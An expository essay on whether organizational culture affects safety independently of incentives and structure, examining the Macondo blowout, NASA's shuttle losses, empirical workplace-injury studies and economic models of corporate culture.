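# Whether organizational culture has causal force independent of incentives and structure

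## What would it mean for culture to act on its own?

Organizational culture is the set of beliefs, assumptions and habits that members of an organization share and pass on to newcomers. Psychologists, sociologists and, more recently, economists study it, partly because investigators often name it as a cause of disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Fukushima nuclear meltdown in 2011, and a string of fires and explosions in the oil industry. Critics reply that culture has little force of its own. They think an organization's design and rewards lead people to behave as they do, and that "culture" is a name for the resulting behavior.

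If the critics are right, a board that wants fewer accidents should change its bonuses and reporting lines rather than its employees' attitudes. But if culture does act on its own, two firms with the same bonuses and organization chart may carry very different risks, and an outsider who looks only at the charts will miss the difference.

### One blowout, two explanations

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people and seriously injuring 17. BP was the well's main operator, and a contractor, Transocean, owned and ran the rig. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), staff of both companies misread a pressure test and believed cement had sealed the bottom of the well. Oil and gas then flowed for almost an hour before anyone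 noticed.

The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by a team that specialists in catastrophic risk had set up, used culture to explain why they misread it and why nobody noticed. It said that BP's teams "did not possess a functional Safety Culture" and that they watched for trips and falls but lost sight of the big picture. The group conceded that there was perhaps no clear evidence that anyone consciously put cost before safety. It thought this missed the point because, in its view, an organization's "unconscious mind" governs what its people do.

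In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work* (2014), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who advised the Chemical Safety Board on the accident, pointed instead to bonuses that encouraged speed and production, and to safety experts at BP who had little power, lacked strong reporting lines to the centre and answered to commercial managers. Hopkins and Maslen, in *Introduction*, describe bonuses at every level of BP that depended largely on productivity and low costs. Hopkins considered campaigns to instil a safety culture on the front line wishful thinking at best, and at worst a disguised way of blaming the workers.

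The two sides largely agree about what happened at BP but disagree about which facts are the cause and which are the symptoms. The Study Group also wrote about management's wish to "close the competitive gap", and Hopkins also proposed a cultural remedy, which was for the industry to retell the stories of its worst accidents. Other investigators have declined to choose between culture and structure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that NASA's "organizational culture and structure" had as much to do with the shuttle accident as the foam that came off the fuel tank.

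### What the words cover

Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist, placed culture in a group's basic assumptions. *Organizational Culture and Performance*, by Martinez, Beaulieu and colleagues, adopts his 1985 definition, in which a group works out how to deal with the outside world and hold itself together, and members come to regard the answers that work well enough as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. *Safety Culture*, a National Academies chapter on the offshore oil industry, describes Schein's three layers of culture: artifacts that any visitor can see, such as dress; the beliefs and values that people profess; and underlying assumptions that nobody thinks to mention. These layers can conflict. The Chemical Safety Board's lessons from Macondo included mismatches among proclaimed values, actual practices and unstated assumptions.

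Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, prefers a plainer definition, "the way we do things around here". It covers both collective practices and the sense that they are the right ones. If holding the handrail on the stairs is part of the culture, a colleague who lets go gets a reminder, or at least a raised eyebrow. On Hopkins's own campus, signs tell cyclists to dismount, but nobody does and there are no consequences, so dismounting is not part of the culture, even if the university wants it to be.

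The choice of definition affects whether culture can explain conduct. If culture is a group's practices, it can hardly explain them. Hopkins accepts this, and would generally use the word to describe a group's behaviour and look for the explanation elsewhere. The assumptions that Schein calls culture lie behind conduct and could in principle cause it. A definition that includes both beliefs and habits leaves the question open, as long as anyone testing it measures culture separately from the conduct it is supposed to explain.

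Safety culture is the part of an organization's culture that affects how people notice hazards, report them and weigh them against other goals. Official definitions differ. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quoted by the National Academies, defines it as a collective commitment to put safety above competing goals, which makes "bad safety culture" close to a contradiction. Britain's Health and Safety Commission defines it as the mix of values, competencies and behaviour that determines how committed to safety and how proficient at it an organization is, and that mix can be good or bad. Hopkins finds the term so hopelessly confused that he would abandon it. Only the second, neutral definition is useful for a causal question, because answering one requires comparing organizations that have more safety culture with organizations that have less.

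Researchers usually study safety culture through surveys of safety climate, the perceptions that staff share about how much priority safety really has. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, for example, asks hospital staff how far they agree with 65 statements, including that they are frequently unable to express disagreement with senior doctors. The National Academies call climate a snapshot. The results also depend on who responds, since senior executives tend to rate their organization's safety culture more highly than middle managers and front-line staff do.

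Structure is the formal design of an organization: ownership, reporting lines, decision rights, budgets and written procedures. Incentives are what people and firms gain or lose from their choices through pay, promotion, dismissal, competition, liability and regulation.

A single fact can belong to culture, incentives and structure at once. Suppose that no engineer at a refinery who has halted production for a safety check has ever become a manager, though no handbook contains such a rule. This pattern is an incentive, because halting production keeps an engineer from being promoted. It is also partly structural, because it determines who will run the plant. And it exists only because the managers share an idea of who is management material, which newcomers learn from longer-serving colleagues. Martinez and colleagues make a similar point by asking fellow academics whether they could articulate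 their own department's tenure policy.

One rough way to sort such cases is to ask what it would take to get rid of the rule. It was mostly structure if the company could end it by publishing new promotion criteria, and mostly culture if managers would read the new criteria and go on promoting the same sort of person. Many rules will fall in between, and two honest investigators can classify the same rule differently.

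### Mirror, channel or separate cause

On the most sceptical view, culture only reflects structure and incentives. Hopkins comes close to this when he argues that structure creates culture. Lorsch and Gandhi, in *Culture Is Not the Culprit*, criticize the habit of prescribing a culture fix whenever an organization gets into serious trouble, as commentators did for General Motors after its 2014 recall crisis. In its strict form, the sceptical view implies that we can learn about an organization's structure and incentives from its culture, but that changing the culture alone would not affect them.

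Others treat culture as a mediator, a factor through which another cause works. For example, a bonus for output might teach people to keep quiet about small leaks, and that habit might later allow a large one. The bonus explains the habit, but the habit is still a cause of the accident, which would not have happened without it. Martinez and colleagues, who regard culture as partly a result of economic activity and partly a determinant of it, add that culture affects performance through what people do. A statistician who controls for the right actions should therefore see the measured effect of culture shrink, perhaps to nothing, even though culture may have produced those actions.

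The third possibility is that culture has some force of its own. Cultures would then differ for reasons other than current structure and incentives, such as the founder's example, an early accident or who happened to join, and those differences would have effects. A culture can both transmit incentives and act as a separate cause.

A moderator is a factor that changes how strongly, or in which direction, another cause works. For example, the same output bonus might stop staff at one plant from reporting leaks but have little effect at another, where people think badly of a colleague who hides one.

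Three tests help distinguish these possibilities. The test of variation is whether culture differs where structure and incentives are alike. The test of effect is whether that difference changes outcomes. The test of durability is whether the difference survives a change in structure or incentives. If culture only mirrors its surroundings, plants with matching designs and rewards will have matching cultures, so culture will fail the test of variation. If culture is purely a channel for structure and incentives, changing it can still change outcomes, but it will not differ between matched plants and will change when the bonus scheme does.

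Some cultures may meet the tests of variation and effect but fail the test of durability. Relying on such a firm's good character is risky because the character, though real, gives way just when financial incentives start to oppose it. Durability is also a matter of degree. Almost any habit outlives its cause by a few weeks, so the test is whether it lasts long enough to matter for the hazard in question.

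### A worked example

A small invented model makes the distinctions exact. Let R be the number of hazard reports that a plant's staff file each month, and suppose that the plants contain equally many hazards, so that more reports are better. Let P stand for production pressure, C for the strength of the safety culture and H for the plant's history. Two equations connect them:

R = 10 − 2P + 3C

C = 4 − P + H

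Pressure lowers reporting directly, perhaps because busy people skip the paperwork, and it also wears down the culture. Putting the second equation into the first gives R = 10 − 2P + 3(4 − P + H), which simplifies to:

R = 22 − 5P + 3H

| Plant | Pressure P | History H | Culture C | Reports R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| South | 1 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| East | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

South and East have the same history, but East is under one more unit of pressure. That extra unit reduces East's reports by five, two directly and three through culture, so culture is a mediator here. North and South are under equal pressure, but their histories differ by two units, which produces a gap of six reports. All six come through culture and none is due to present incentives, so the plants pass the tests of variation and effect. If pressure rises by one unit at both plants, North falls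 to 18 reports and South to 12. The gap is still six, so they also pass the test of durability.

North and East show how the Macondo dispute can arise between people who have all their facts right. The two plants differ by 11 reports. An investigator who surveys culture finds scores of 5 and 2, multiplies the difference by three and assigns nine of the 11 reports to culture. A colleague who studies production targets assigns five to pressure. Their figures add up to 14 rather than 11 because both include the three reports that pressure removes through its effect on culture. Both are correct, because the first investigator asked what lies closest to the outcome and the second asked what set it going.

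In the model, culture never moderates the effect of pressure, because one more unit of pressure reduces reports by five at every plant. Moderation would require that direct effect to depend on C. The model also holds history (H) constant over time. If H halved every year, the gap between North and South would shrink from six reports to three and then to one and a half, and an observer who came late might conclude that culture had never mattered. H may itself be a result of old incentives, such as a decade of generous maintenance budgets under an earlier owner. Culture would then be independent of current incentives but not of past ones. The three tests can establish only independence from current incentives, but that is what matters to someone comparing two firms now.

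### Why the tests are hard to run

Investigators have to work out the values of C and H themselves. People usually assess a culture after something has gone wrong, when they already know the outcome. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, calls the resulting problem a halo effect, the tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression. The psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, when they had all done about equally well. Members of the supposedly successful groups remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change. Staw's working paper *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1974) offers this effect as an "alternative interpretation" of studies that compare organizations at a single moment.

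Survivors of an explosion are in much the same position as Staw's subjects, except that their feedback is true. Rosenzweig stresses that collecting more evidence does not fix the error, because the bias runs in one direction and does not average out. The Chemical Safety Board collected almost a million documents on Macondo, but their number alone does not remove this bias. Documents written before the blowout are free of the halo effect, though an investigator who knows the outcome still chooses which of them to quote. Accident inquiries also lack a comparison group. Rosenzweig faults a famous management book for studying only excellent companies, and disaster reports similarly cover only companies that had disasters, so they cannot show how many firms had the same habits and no blowout.

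Another weakness is that "culture" easily becomes a name for whatever other explanations leave unexplained. In the chapter *Safety is not proprietary*, the national commission on the spill called for a "fundamental transformation" of the industry's safety culture. *How BP Commission Dropped Ball*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, found the commission's phrase "culture of complacency" not very illuminating and asked what the board and senior managers had done. Hopkins makes the same complaint about root causes. Saying that BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, had a culture of casual compliance is useful because it groups scattered behaviour under one heading and raises the question of why people behaved that way. But calling that culture the root cause ends the inquiry before the question is answered.

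Statistical studies also have trouble separating culture from unmeasured factors. If a researcher matches plants on everything they can measure and attributes the remaining difference in accident rates to culture, that difference also includes the effects of the age of the pipes, the skill of one manager, and luck.

Reformers make the effect of culture harder to isolate because, for understandable reasons, they change everything at once. Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010) reports that in September 2010 BP announced the departure of its head of exploration and production, a review of its incentives, and a new safety chief with representatives in each business unit who had authority to intervene. No one could tell from a later improvement which of these changes had caused it.

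The best-known success in the field has the same flaw. A team at Johns Hopkins designed a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. The median quarterly rate in more than 100 Michigan units fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero. Admirers credited a checklist of five simple practices. Martinez and colleagues, one of whom helped to lead the work, point out that the programme also set out to change the units' culture and gave nurses the power to stop a doctor who skipped a step. That power is a decision right and therefore part of structure, while a nurse's readiness to use it against a senior surgeon is part of culture, so the infection rates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

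The National Academies cite several meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies) in which a stronger safety culture is associated with better compliance and fewer accidents, although Hopkins quotes a Safety Institute of Australia review that found little evidence of a link. Even a firm correlation would not establish the direction of causation, since a run of accidents can lead employees to rate their safety culture lower in surveys. *Organizational Performance as a Dependent Variable* describes how researchers sometimes concede that their data cannot support causal claims about performance, then make those claims anyway.

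Martinez and colleagues propose a better design, which follows the same units over time:

Y_it = θ_i + κ_t + β·c_it + X_it·δ

Y_it is the outcome in unit i during period t, such as its infection rate. The term θ_i captures everything about the unit that never changes, κ_t captures whatever affects all units in that period, c_it is the culture score, and X_it stands for other measured factors, with δ for their effects. The coefficient of interest, β, measures how a unit's infection rate changes with its own culture score, which is a narrower question than the usual comparison between hospitals.

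This removes a great deal of confusion, but in the invented plants it also removes the durable part of culture, which is what the whole dispute is about. History never changes within a plant, so θ_i absorbs it and the durable part of culture with it. The only variation left in culture is what pressure causes. If the researcher has no measure of pressure, each one-point fall in culture coincides with a loss of five reports, and the estimate of β is 5 when the true figure is 3. If the researcher does measure pressure, culture and pressure are perfectly correlated within each plant, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Estimating β correctly requires a case in which one of them changed and the other did not.

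## Does culture simply follow structure and incentives?

Hopkins thinks culture mostly follows structure and incentives. He argues that habits at work depend on what an organization measures and rewards, and on who has the authority to insist on it. Senior leaders control these things, and campaigns aimed at attitudes seldom work because they leave them unchanged. He concludes that efforts to change culture should focus on structure.

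In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Hopkins draws on cases from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force to argue that decentralized firms let profit and production take precedence over safety, while central control of risk favours what he calls a culture of operational excellence. The book's subtitle is *How structure creates culture*, but its first page makes the milder claim that structure determines culture "to a large extent" (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog, *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*).

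### Trains, shipyards and seat belts

One of Hopkins's examples is punctuality on the railways. The inquiry into a train crash at Glenbrook, in New South Wales, named a culture of on-time running as one of the causes, because the driver was speeding to make up lost time. Hopkins describes the practices that kept that culture going. Trains had to arrive within three minutes of schedule, and top management received punctuality figures twice a day. A late driver faced intimidating questions from a supervisor, then from a more senior manager if the answers were unsatisfactory, and in extreme cases a fine or a day's suspension.

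Structure and incentives can also promote safety. Air traffic controllers are also under pressure to handle as many flights as possible, but their organizations record and study every "breakdown of separation", in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, even if they are still more than a mile apart. Hopkins wants drilling companies to do the same with well kicks, in which drillers temporarily lose control of a well. A month before the Macondo blowout, the crew took about half an hour to recognize a kick.

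Hopkins uses a Shell project to show that leaders can change culture. Shell planned to build a large vessel in a Korean shipyard at a time when many workers died in such yards. It wrote into the contract that if anyone died, the senior manager of that area would lose their job immediately. A manager lost their job after the first death, and Hopkins says that behaviour in the yard changed immediately, though he gives no figures. When an eminent conference speaker said that changing the culture of a big organization takes five to seven years, Hopkins thought this was nonsense because, in his view, the change begins as soon as top managers behave differently and there are consequences.

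On this account, attitudes change after behavior does. Hopkins remembers when people thought seat-belt wearers were fussy. Governments then made belts compulsory, and the police fined people who didn't wear them. Drivers complained but buckled up, and eventually most came to think that belts were a good idea.

Ted Baker, a former chief inspector of hospitals who now chairs England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, applies the argument to medicine. In *Culture follows structure*, Baker (2026) observes that major inquiries into patient safety have called for cultural change for thirty years, yet the same failures keep recurring, sometimes in the same organizations. He considers staff silence a rational adaptation to a workplace where speaking up achieves nothing. He would require hospitals to run a safety management system, as airlines must, and would make named board members accountable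 for safety.

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the MIT sociologist Susan Silbey argues that talk of safety culture often puts responsibility on the workers with the least authority. She found more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980, and she links this growth to the weakening of unions, regulators and liability law. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an American industry spokesman pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors there found hundreds of longstanding violations.

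Silbey agrees with Hopkins about campaigns, but she would not call culture simply an effect of structure, because she regards it as both a product of what people do and the context in which they do it.

### When financial pressure changes

If habits follow rewards, safety should worsen when a firm comes under financial pressure and improve when the pressure lifts. Researchers in accounting and finance have tested this with injury records.

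Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied firms whose quarterly earnings met stock analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents. Managers of these firms are the most likely to have strained to meet the forecast, since missing it can be expensive. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

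UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that Caskey and Ozel linked 868 firms to more than 35,000 yearly injury records, which the firms' individual workplaces filed with OSHA, the US safety regulator, from 2002 to 2011. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in the group under earnings pressure and 3.69 in the rest. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher under pressure, a difference they summarize as roughly 12%.

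They also looked for the mechanism. Injuries in the pressured firms rose with output per employee, which suggests faster work or longer hours. They also rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes safety training. The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and among firms that depended on government contracts. Hopkins and Silbey would expect all of this. But these findings are correlations, and firms that land within two cents of a forecast may be unusual in other ways.

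Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied a case in which stock-market pressure goes away. In a private equity buyout of a listed company, an investment firm buys all the shares and takes the company off the stock market. The researchers compared workplaces of companies bought between 1997 and 2007 with up to five others of similar size in the same narrow industry, over the four years before and after the buyout. Their main equation, slightly abbreviated, was:

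Injuries_it = α_i + φ_jt + β·Post_t + γ·(Buyout_i × Post_it) + error

Injuries_it is the number of injuries per employee at workplace i in year t. As in the hospital equation, α_i removes lasting differences between workplaces and φ_jt removes the shocks of each year, here separately for each industry j. Post is 1 in the years after the buyout and 0 before it, and Buyout is 1 for the acquired workplaces. The coefficient γ measures how much more the injury rate changed at the acquired workplaces than in the comparison group.

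Injuries per employee fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 percentage points, or 11% to 15% of the earlier average. At an average acquired workplace, with 448 employees, that is three or four fewer injuries a year. The drop does not appear to be just a result of firms reporting fewer injuries, because OSHA's surprise inspections also became 22% or 29% less likely to find a serious violation, depending on how many comparison workplaces the researchers used.

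The reason for this decline is less clear. Injuries fell more at companies with many analysts and shareholders who traded often, and they did not clearly change after buyouts of companies that were already private. Both facts suggest that relief from stock market pressure helped, but Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Executives they interviewed credited closer monitoring and a return to core operations. Buyouts also usually add debt, which worked in the opposite direction. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, had found that injuries rise with a firm's debt, and injuries fell less after buyouts in which the buyers had borrowed more.

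A buyout changes several things at once, and culture may be one of them. Injuries did not fall until the second year, which fits new equipment and procedures as well as it fits a slow change in habits. Nobody surveyed the workers about their culture before and after the buyout.

Other studies point the same way. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became less safe under publicly traded owners, mainly where productivity rose most. UCLA Anderson Review reports a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who bet on a fall in the share price. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied states that stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation, and attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury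 rates between 1979 and 1994 to this change. The legal change apparently had some of the effect that culture campaigns seek when they encourage people to speak up.

But attention from the stock market is not always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, especially firms with weak internal governance. Managers strain to meet analysts' forecasts, but analysts may also provide some oversight by asking questions.

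These results are strong evidence that incentives affect safety, but they do not rule out other causes. In Caskey and Ozel's pressured group, 47% of workplaces had a low injury rate and 26% had a high one. Much of that variation must come from the type of work, and some may come from culture, which the study did not measure. In the invented example of North, South and East, even an exact estimate of the effect of pressure would not explain the difference of six reports a month between North and South.

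The studies also mostly count sprains, cuts and falls rather than explosions. Hopkins himself points out that prevention of minor injuries can improve without similar progress on major accidents. In some drilling operations a missing finger used to be a badge of honour, until thirty years of pressure from the top ended that. He sees little sign of a similar shift on major accidents.

### Who chooses the structure?

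The claim that leaders control structure and incentives is the weakest part of the argument, because it doesn't explain why different leaders choose different ones. Shell could have accepted the shipyard's death rate, as the yard's other customers apparently did. Hopkins says Shell's own culture and its European setting would not have tolerated so many deaths. So in his own example, the contract clause followed from a belief about acceptable risk.

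Hopkins answers that leaders' priorities may in turn depend on regulators, shareholders and public opinion, so Shell's managers may simply have brought priorities formed under European pressure with them to Korea. That is plausible and makes the theory testable. If outside pressure sets priorities, priorities set structure and structure sets culture, then firms with the same regulator, customers and investors should end up with much the same culture.

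The coal study hints that culture may not simply follow structure and incentives. Safety worsened most at mines whose previous private owner had stronger local ties. Perhaps those owners felt an obligation to neighbours whose sons worked underground, or perhaps they feared for their local reputation, which is a kind of incentive. Either way, they had apparently been running safer mines than the formal rules and the coal price required, and that restraint ended when they sold.

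The failure of culture campaigns is also weaker evidence than it seems. Posters and workshops would fail to change a culture held in place by incentives, but they would also fail if the culture had a strong hold of its own. We therefore can't infer much from a failed campaign about what held the culture in place. BP's programme at Texas City, which taught staff to report warning signs but provided no resources to act on them, shows that a campaign fails without structural support, but not what structural changes alone would have achieved.

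Baker's version has a different problem. He says the hospitals with the strongest safety cultures were those where leaders asked hard questions and staff believed that raising a concern would make a difference. He calls these "structural features", but a belief that staff share is culture on almost any definition, including the one used here. If structure includes how people habitually behave and what they expect of one another, culture follows structure by definition, so no hospital could be a counterexample.

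Even the seat belt example supports Hopkins's argument less than he supposes. He notes that a driver who now sets off unbelted is likely to feel unsafe. If so, many people would keep buckling up after the fines stopped, and the habit the law created would pass the test of durability.

### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost a space shuttle in 1986, carried out extensive reforms, and lost another in 2003. This sequence looks like a direct test of whether a culture can outlast a change in structure.

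Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, when hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring in one of the booster rockets. O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, called for a flight rate that matched NASA's resources and a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA flew no shuttle for 32 months. It transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, moved control of the programme to headquarters, brought astronauts into management and built systems to track anomalies.

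Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing and caused the loss of the orbiter. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had grown used to that as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the agency's human space flight culture had "remained intact" through the reforms and had resisted changes that outsiders imposed.

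Much of the case against this conclusion rests on the board's own evidence. NASA never gave the new safety office the direct authority the commission wanted. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had written a study of Challenger and then worked on the Columbia board's staff, adds in *System Effects* that their funding came from the activities they were supposed to oversee. She also describes how the financial pressure returned. Funding rose after Challenger and then fell. In the decade before Columbia, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the workforce shrank from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA cut its safety staff again and handed more oversight to contractors. Meanwhile, the International Space Station needed shuttle flights on a timetable.

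NASA is a poor test of how durable culture is, because it left the most important structural reform undone and the old incentives returned. Hopkins's theory predicts that the old habits would return with them. The board's wording is compatible with this. Soon after stating that the culture remained intact, the board writes that practices such as a silent safety programme "had returned" by the eve of the accident. If those practices lapsed and came back along with the budget cuts, they suggest that the culture was not durable.

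Some of the evidence is harder to explain by structure alone. The board traces NASA's self-image to the successes of the Apollo moon programme, when the agency's budget peaked at almost 4% of federal spending. Since the early 1970s it has received about 1% or less, and the race with the Soviet Union is long over. Yet the board found that staff still thought of NASA as a "perfect place", uniquely able to fly people into space, and had trouble accepting criticism. This belief had outlived the conditions that produced it by about thirty years. Current incentives may have helped to preserve it, though. NASA needed ambitious goals to defend its share of the budget, which gave it reason to favour people who said the goals were achievable.

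Vaughan also notes that NASA always stopped flying when it saw a clear threat to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Schedule pressure prevailed where engineers had come to believe that a defect was tolerable, and each safe landing strengthened that belief. Pressure can explain why nobody halted the programme to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly, but it cannot explain on its own why foam counted as ambiguous and a cracked duct did not. That distinction came from a shared judgement, which engineers had built up from the flight record and newcomers adopted from their colleagues.

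After Columbia, NASA tried to change its culture directly, an attempt Hopkins could have used as an example in his lectures. In mid-December 2003 it invited bids for a cultural analysis, due in three weeks, and later extended the deadline by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. Only 40% of staff answered the contractor's survey. The contractor then trained managers to listen and engineers to speak up but, by Vaughan's account, did nothing about schedule pressure or the distribution of power.

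NASA also had trouble with the structural remedy. The board had asked for an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Before seeing those details, NASA had rushed to design a safety centre that turned out not to be what the board wanted. Vaughan reports that the independent authority was controversial inside the agency, partly because it was hard to fit into existing operations and partly because it clashed with insiders' ideas about how things should work and who should be accountable. Those ideas were part of NASA's culture, and they now made its structure harder to change.

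## How can identical firms end up with different cultures?

Hopkins's theory predicts that firms under the same pressures will have much the same culture. Economists usually explain conduct by incentives, but since the 1980s several have built theories in which firms that are formally alike develop different cultures and keep them.

### A principle for surprises

David Kreps, an economist at Stanford, first presented his theory at a conference in Japan in 1984. He started from the fact that an employment contract can't specify what to do in every situation, because some situations will surprise both the employer and the employee. When the contract doesn't cover a situation, the employer usually decides what happens. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that this works as long as employees trust the employer to act fairly and the employer has a stake in keeping a reputation for fairness.

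Surprises make fairness hard to judge, though. Suppose a company promises to treat people well if they stop work over a safety concern. A technician halts a production line because of a strange smell, which turns out to be harmless, and loses a day's pay. Employees might honestly disagree about whether the company has broken its promise, and a reputation is worth little if nobody can tell when the company has lived up to it. Kreps thought firms deal with this by adopting a simple principle, which in this case might be that nobody loses pay for an honest false alarm. The principle will suit some cases badly, but everyone can see whether the company followed it. Kreps defined corporate culture as partly the principle and partly the means of communicating it. *The Economic Efficiency of Corporate Culture* (Camerer and Vepsalainen, 1988) similarly describes culture as a set of broad, unspoken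 rules for circumstances nobody could have imagined.

Such a principle is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a solution people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Two people who lose each other in a crowd often meet again by going to the place that each thinks the other will find conspicuous. The main entrance may be no better than the ticket office, but they have to pick the same one. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person would gain by going elsewhere alone. *Cultural contingency and economic function* concludes more generally that when a game has several equilibria, people may not be able to work out what to expect of one another from the payoffs, so they need something else to go on.

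Two firms with the same pay and the same hazards can therefore settle on different principles. Kreps expected a firm's principle to depend on its history, evolving with the surprises it happened to face. He also attached the reputation to the firm's name rather than to any one manager, so even managers who stay briefly have a reason to protect it.

The theory remains incomplete. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, conceded that economists had no framework for dealing with unforeseen events. Gorton, Grennan and Zentefis (2021), in the survey *Corporate Culture*, judged that this difficulty had brought his approach to a halt. Itoh is more positive, pointing to a growing literature on relational contracts, which are understandings that no court could enforce.

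### Shared knowledge and shared beliefs

Crémer (1993), in a paper also called *Corporate Culture*, set incentives aside. He assumed that employees are perfectly honest but can take in and pass on only a limited amount of information. In his model, culture is the knowledge that many of a firm's employees share and outsiders lack, including special vocabulary, facts about the firm, and rules for dealing with colleagues.

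In Crémer's model two people each choose a number, x₁ and x₂, and the team's payoff is:

Π = A(x₁ + x₂) − (B/2)(x₁ + x₂)² − (C/2)(x₁ − x₂)²

A is the value of output, which neither person knows exactly. B makes each further unit of output worth less, and C is the penalty for failing to match. Both people see some public evidence about A, and each also has private evidence. Crémer proved that there is always a best plan in which they share either all of this information or none of it. The case for sharing gets stronger as C increases.

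Identical firms would face the same choice here and could be expected to share the same amount, but what they share could still differ, because one vocabulary may serve as well as another. Gorton and colleagues recount an example from Crémer's later work on this with Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat, in which a general practitioner refers a patient to a specialist. Precise terms save the specialist time, but the two doctors can learn only so many of them. Terms can also help people recognize hazards. Without one such as air traffic control's "breakdown of separation", people might not think of two aircraft a mile apart as an incident.

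Crémer called his own definition of culture "very one sided" because it covers knowledge and leaves out values. We also can't use his model to learn whether a culture would withstand a bad bonus scheme, because it assumes employees are honest whatever they are paid.

In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, Van den Steen (2010) models a firm whose employees all want it to succeed but disagree about how. The firm can develop shared beliefs without anyone intending it, through hiring, self-selection and learning together under a manager's direction. Two managers who recruit from the same pool on the same terms may build different cultures simply because they started with different opinions.

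In a companion paper, *Culture Clash*, Van den Steen models the effects of agreement within a firm. Staff choose between two methods, A and B, and may disagree about how likely B is to work. A manager delegates more to employees with similar beliefs and checks on them less. But people also run fewer experiments when they agree. Someone who believes in B tests it partly because they expect the result to win over doubters, so they have less to gain from testing it when everyone already agrees. For the same reason, a drilling crew whose members all trust the cement in a well may see little point in testing it again.

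Van den Steen also warns that success may produce a strong culture rather than result from it. In the theory, shared beliefs are stronger in older and more successful firms, so a researcher could find strong cultures at successful firms even if culture had contributed nothing to their success. This differs from the halo effect because the successful firm really does have a stronger culture, so even a perfectly accurate survey would mislead. For example, the staff of a refinery that has gone ten years without a fire may agree on how to run it, but their agreement may not be what prevented fires.

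### Culture in place of contracts

In *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm*, Gorton and Zentefis (2021) ask why General Motors had over 180,000 employees when it could have signed separate contracts with 180,000 suppliers. They answer that contracts always have gaps, which a shared culture can fill inside a firm. A manager should make a part in-house when culture gets better results than a contract would, and otherwise buy it from outside.

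In Gorton and Zentefis's model, the chief executive tells staff what culture she wants but can't control how they interpret her. In 2013 Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, sent employees rules for a company party, including a warning that there was no budget to bail anyone out of jail. Gorton and Zentefis suggest that employees could have taken this to mean they were free to do anything short of getting arrested. In the model, staff compare their interpretations, and the culture forms from the result. Two chief executives could therefore give the same speech to different workforces and end up with different cultures.

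Once the culture has formed, each employee chooses a way of behaving, b. In simplified notation, the employee's utility is:

U = w − λ₁(b − b_own)² − λ₂(b − b_team)² − λ₃(b − b_firm)²

Here w is a fixed wage. The other terms measure the discomfort of departing from one's own values, from the team's culture and from the firm's culture, and each λ is the weight of that discomfort. The best choice is a weighted average of the three standards:

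b* = (λ₁b_own + λ₂b_team + λ₃b_firm) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

The wage doesn't affect the employee's choice because the employee receives it regardless of conduct. Employees on identical pay may therefore behave quite differently, but the assumption of a fixed wage guarantees this result. Gorton and Zentefis leave bonuses to future research, but one is easy to add. If each extra unit of b earned a bonus of s, the employee's best choice of b would rise by s/[2(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)]. Culture would then moderate the effect of the bonus, because the more employees mind departing from the three standards, the less a given bonus changes their behavior, though it always changes it somewhat.

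Cultures in this model also change slowly, because employees interpret a new chief executive through what they learned under the last one. Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick, said after a year that he was disappointed not to have changed Uber's macho culture faster. Clear and repeated communication can gradually weaken the influence of earlier leaders.

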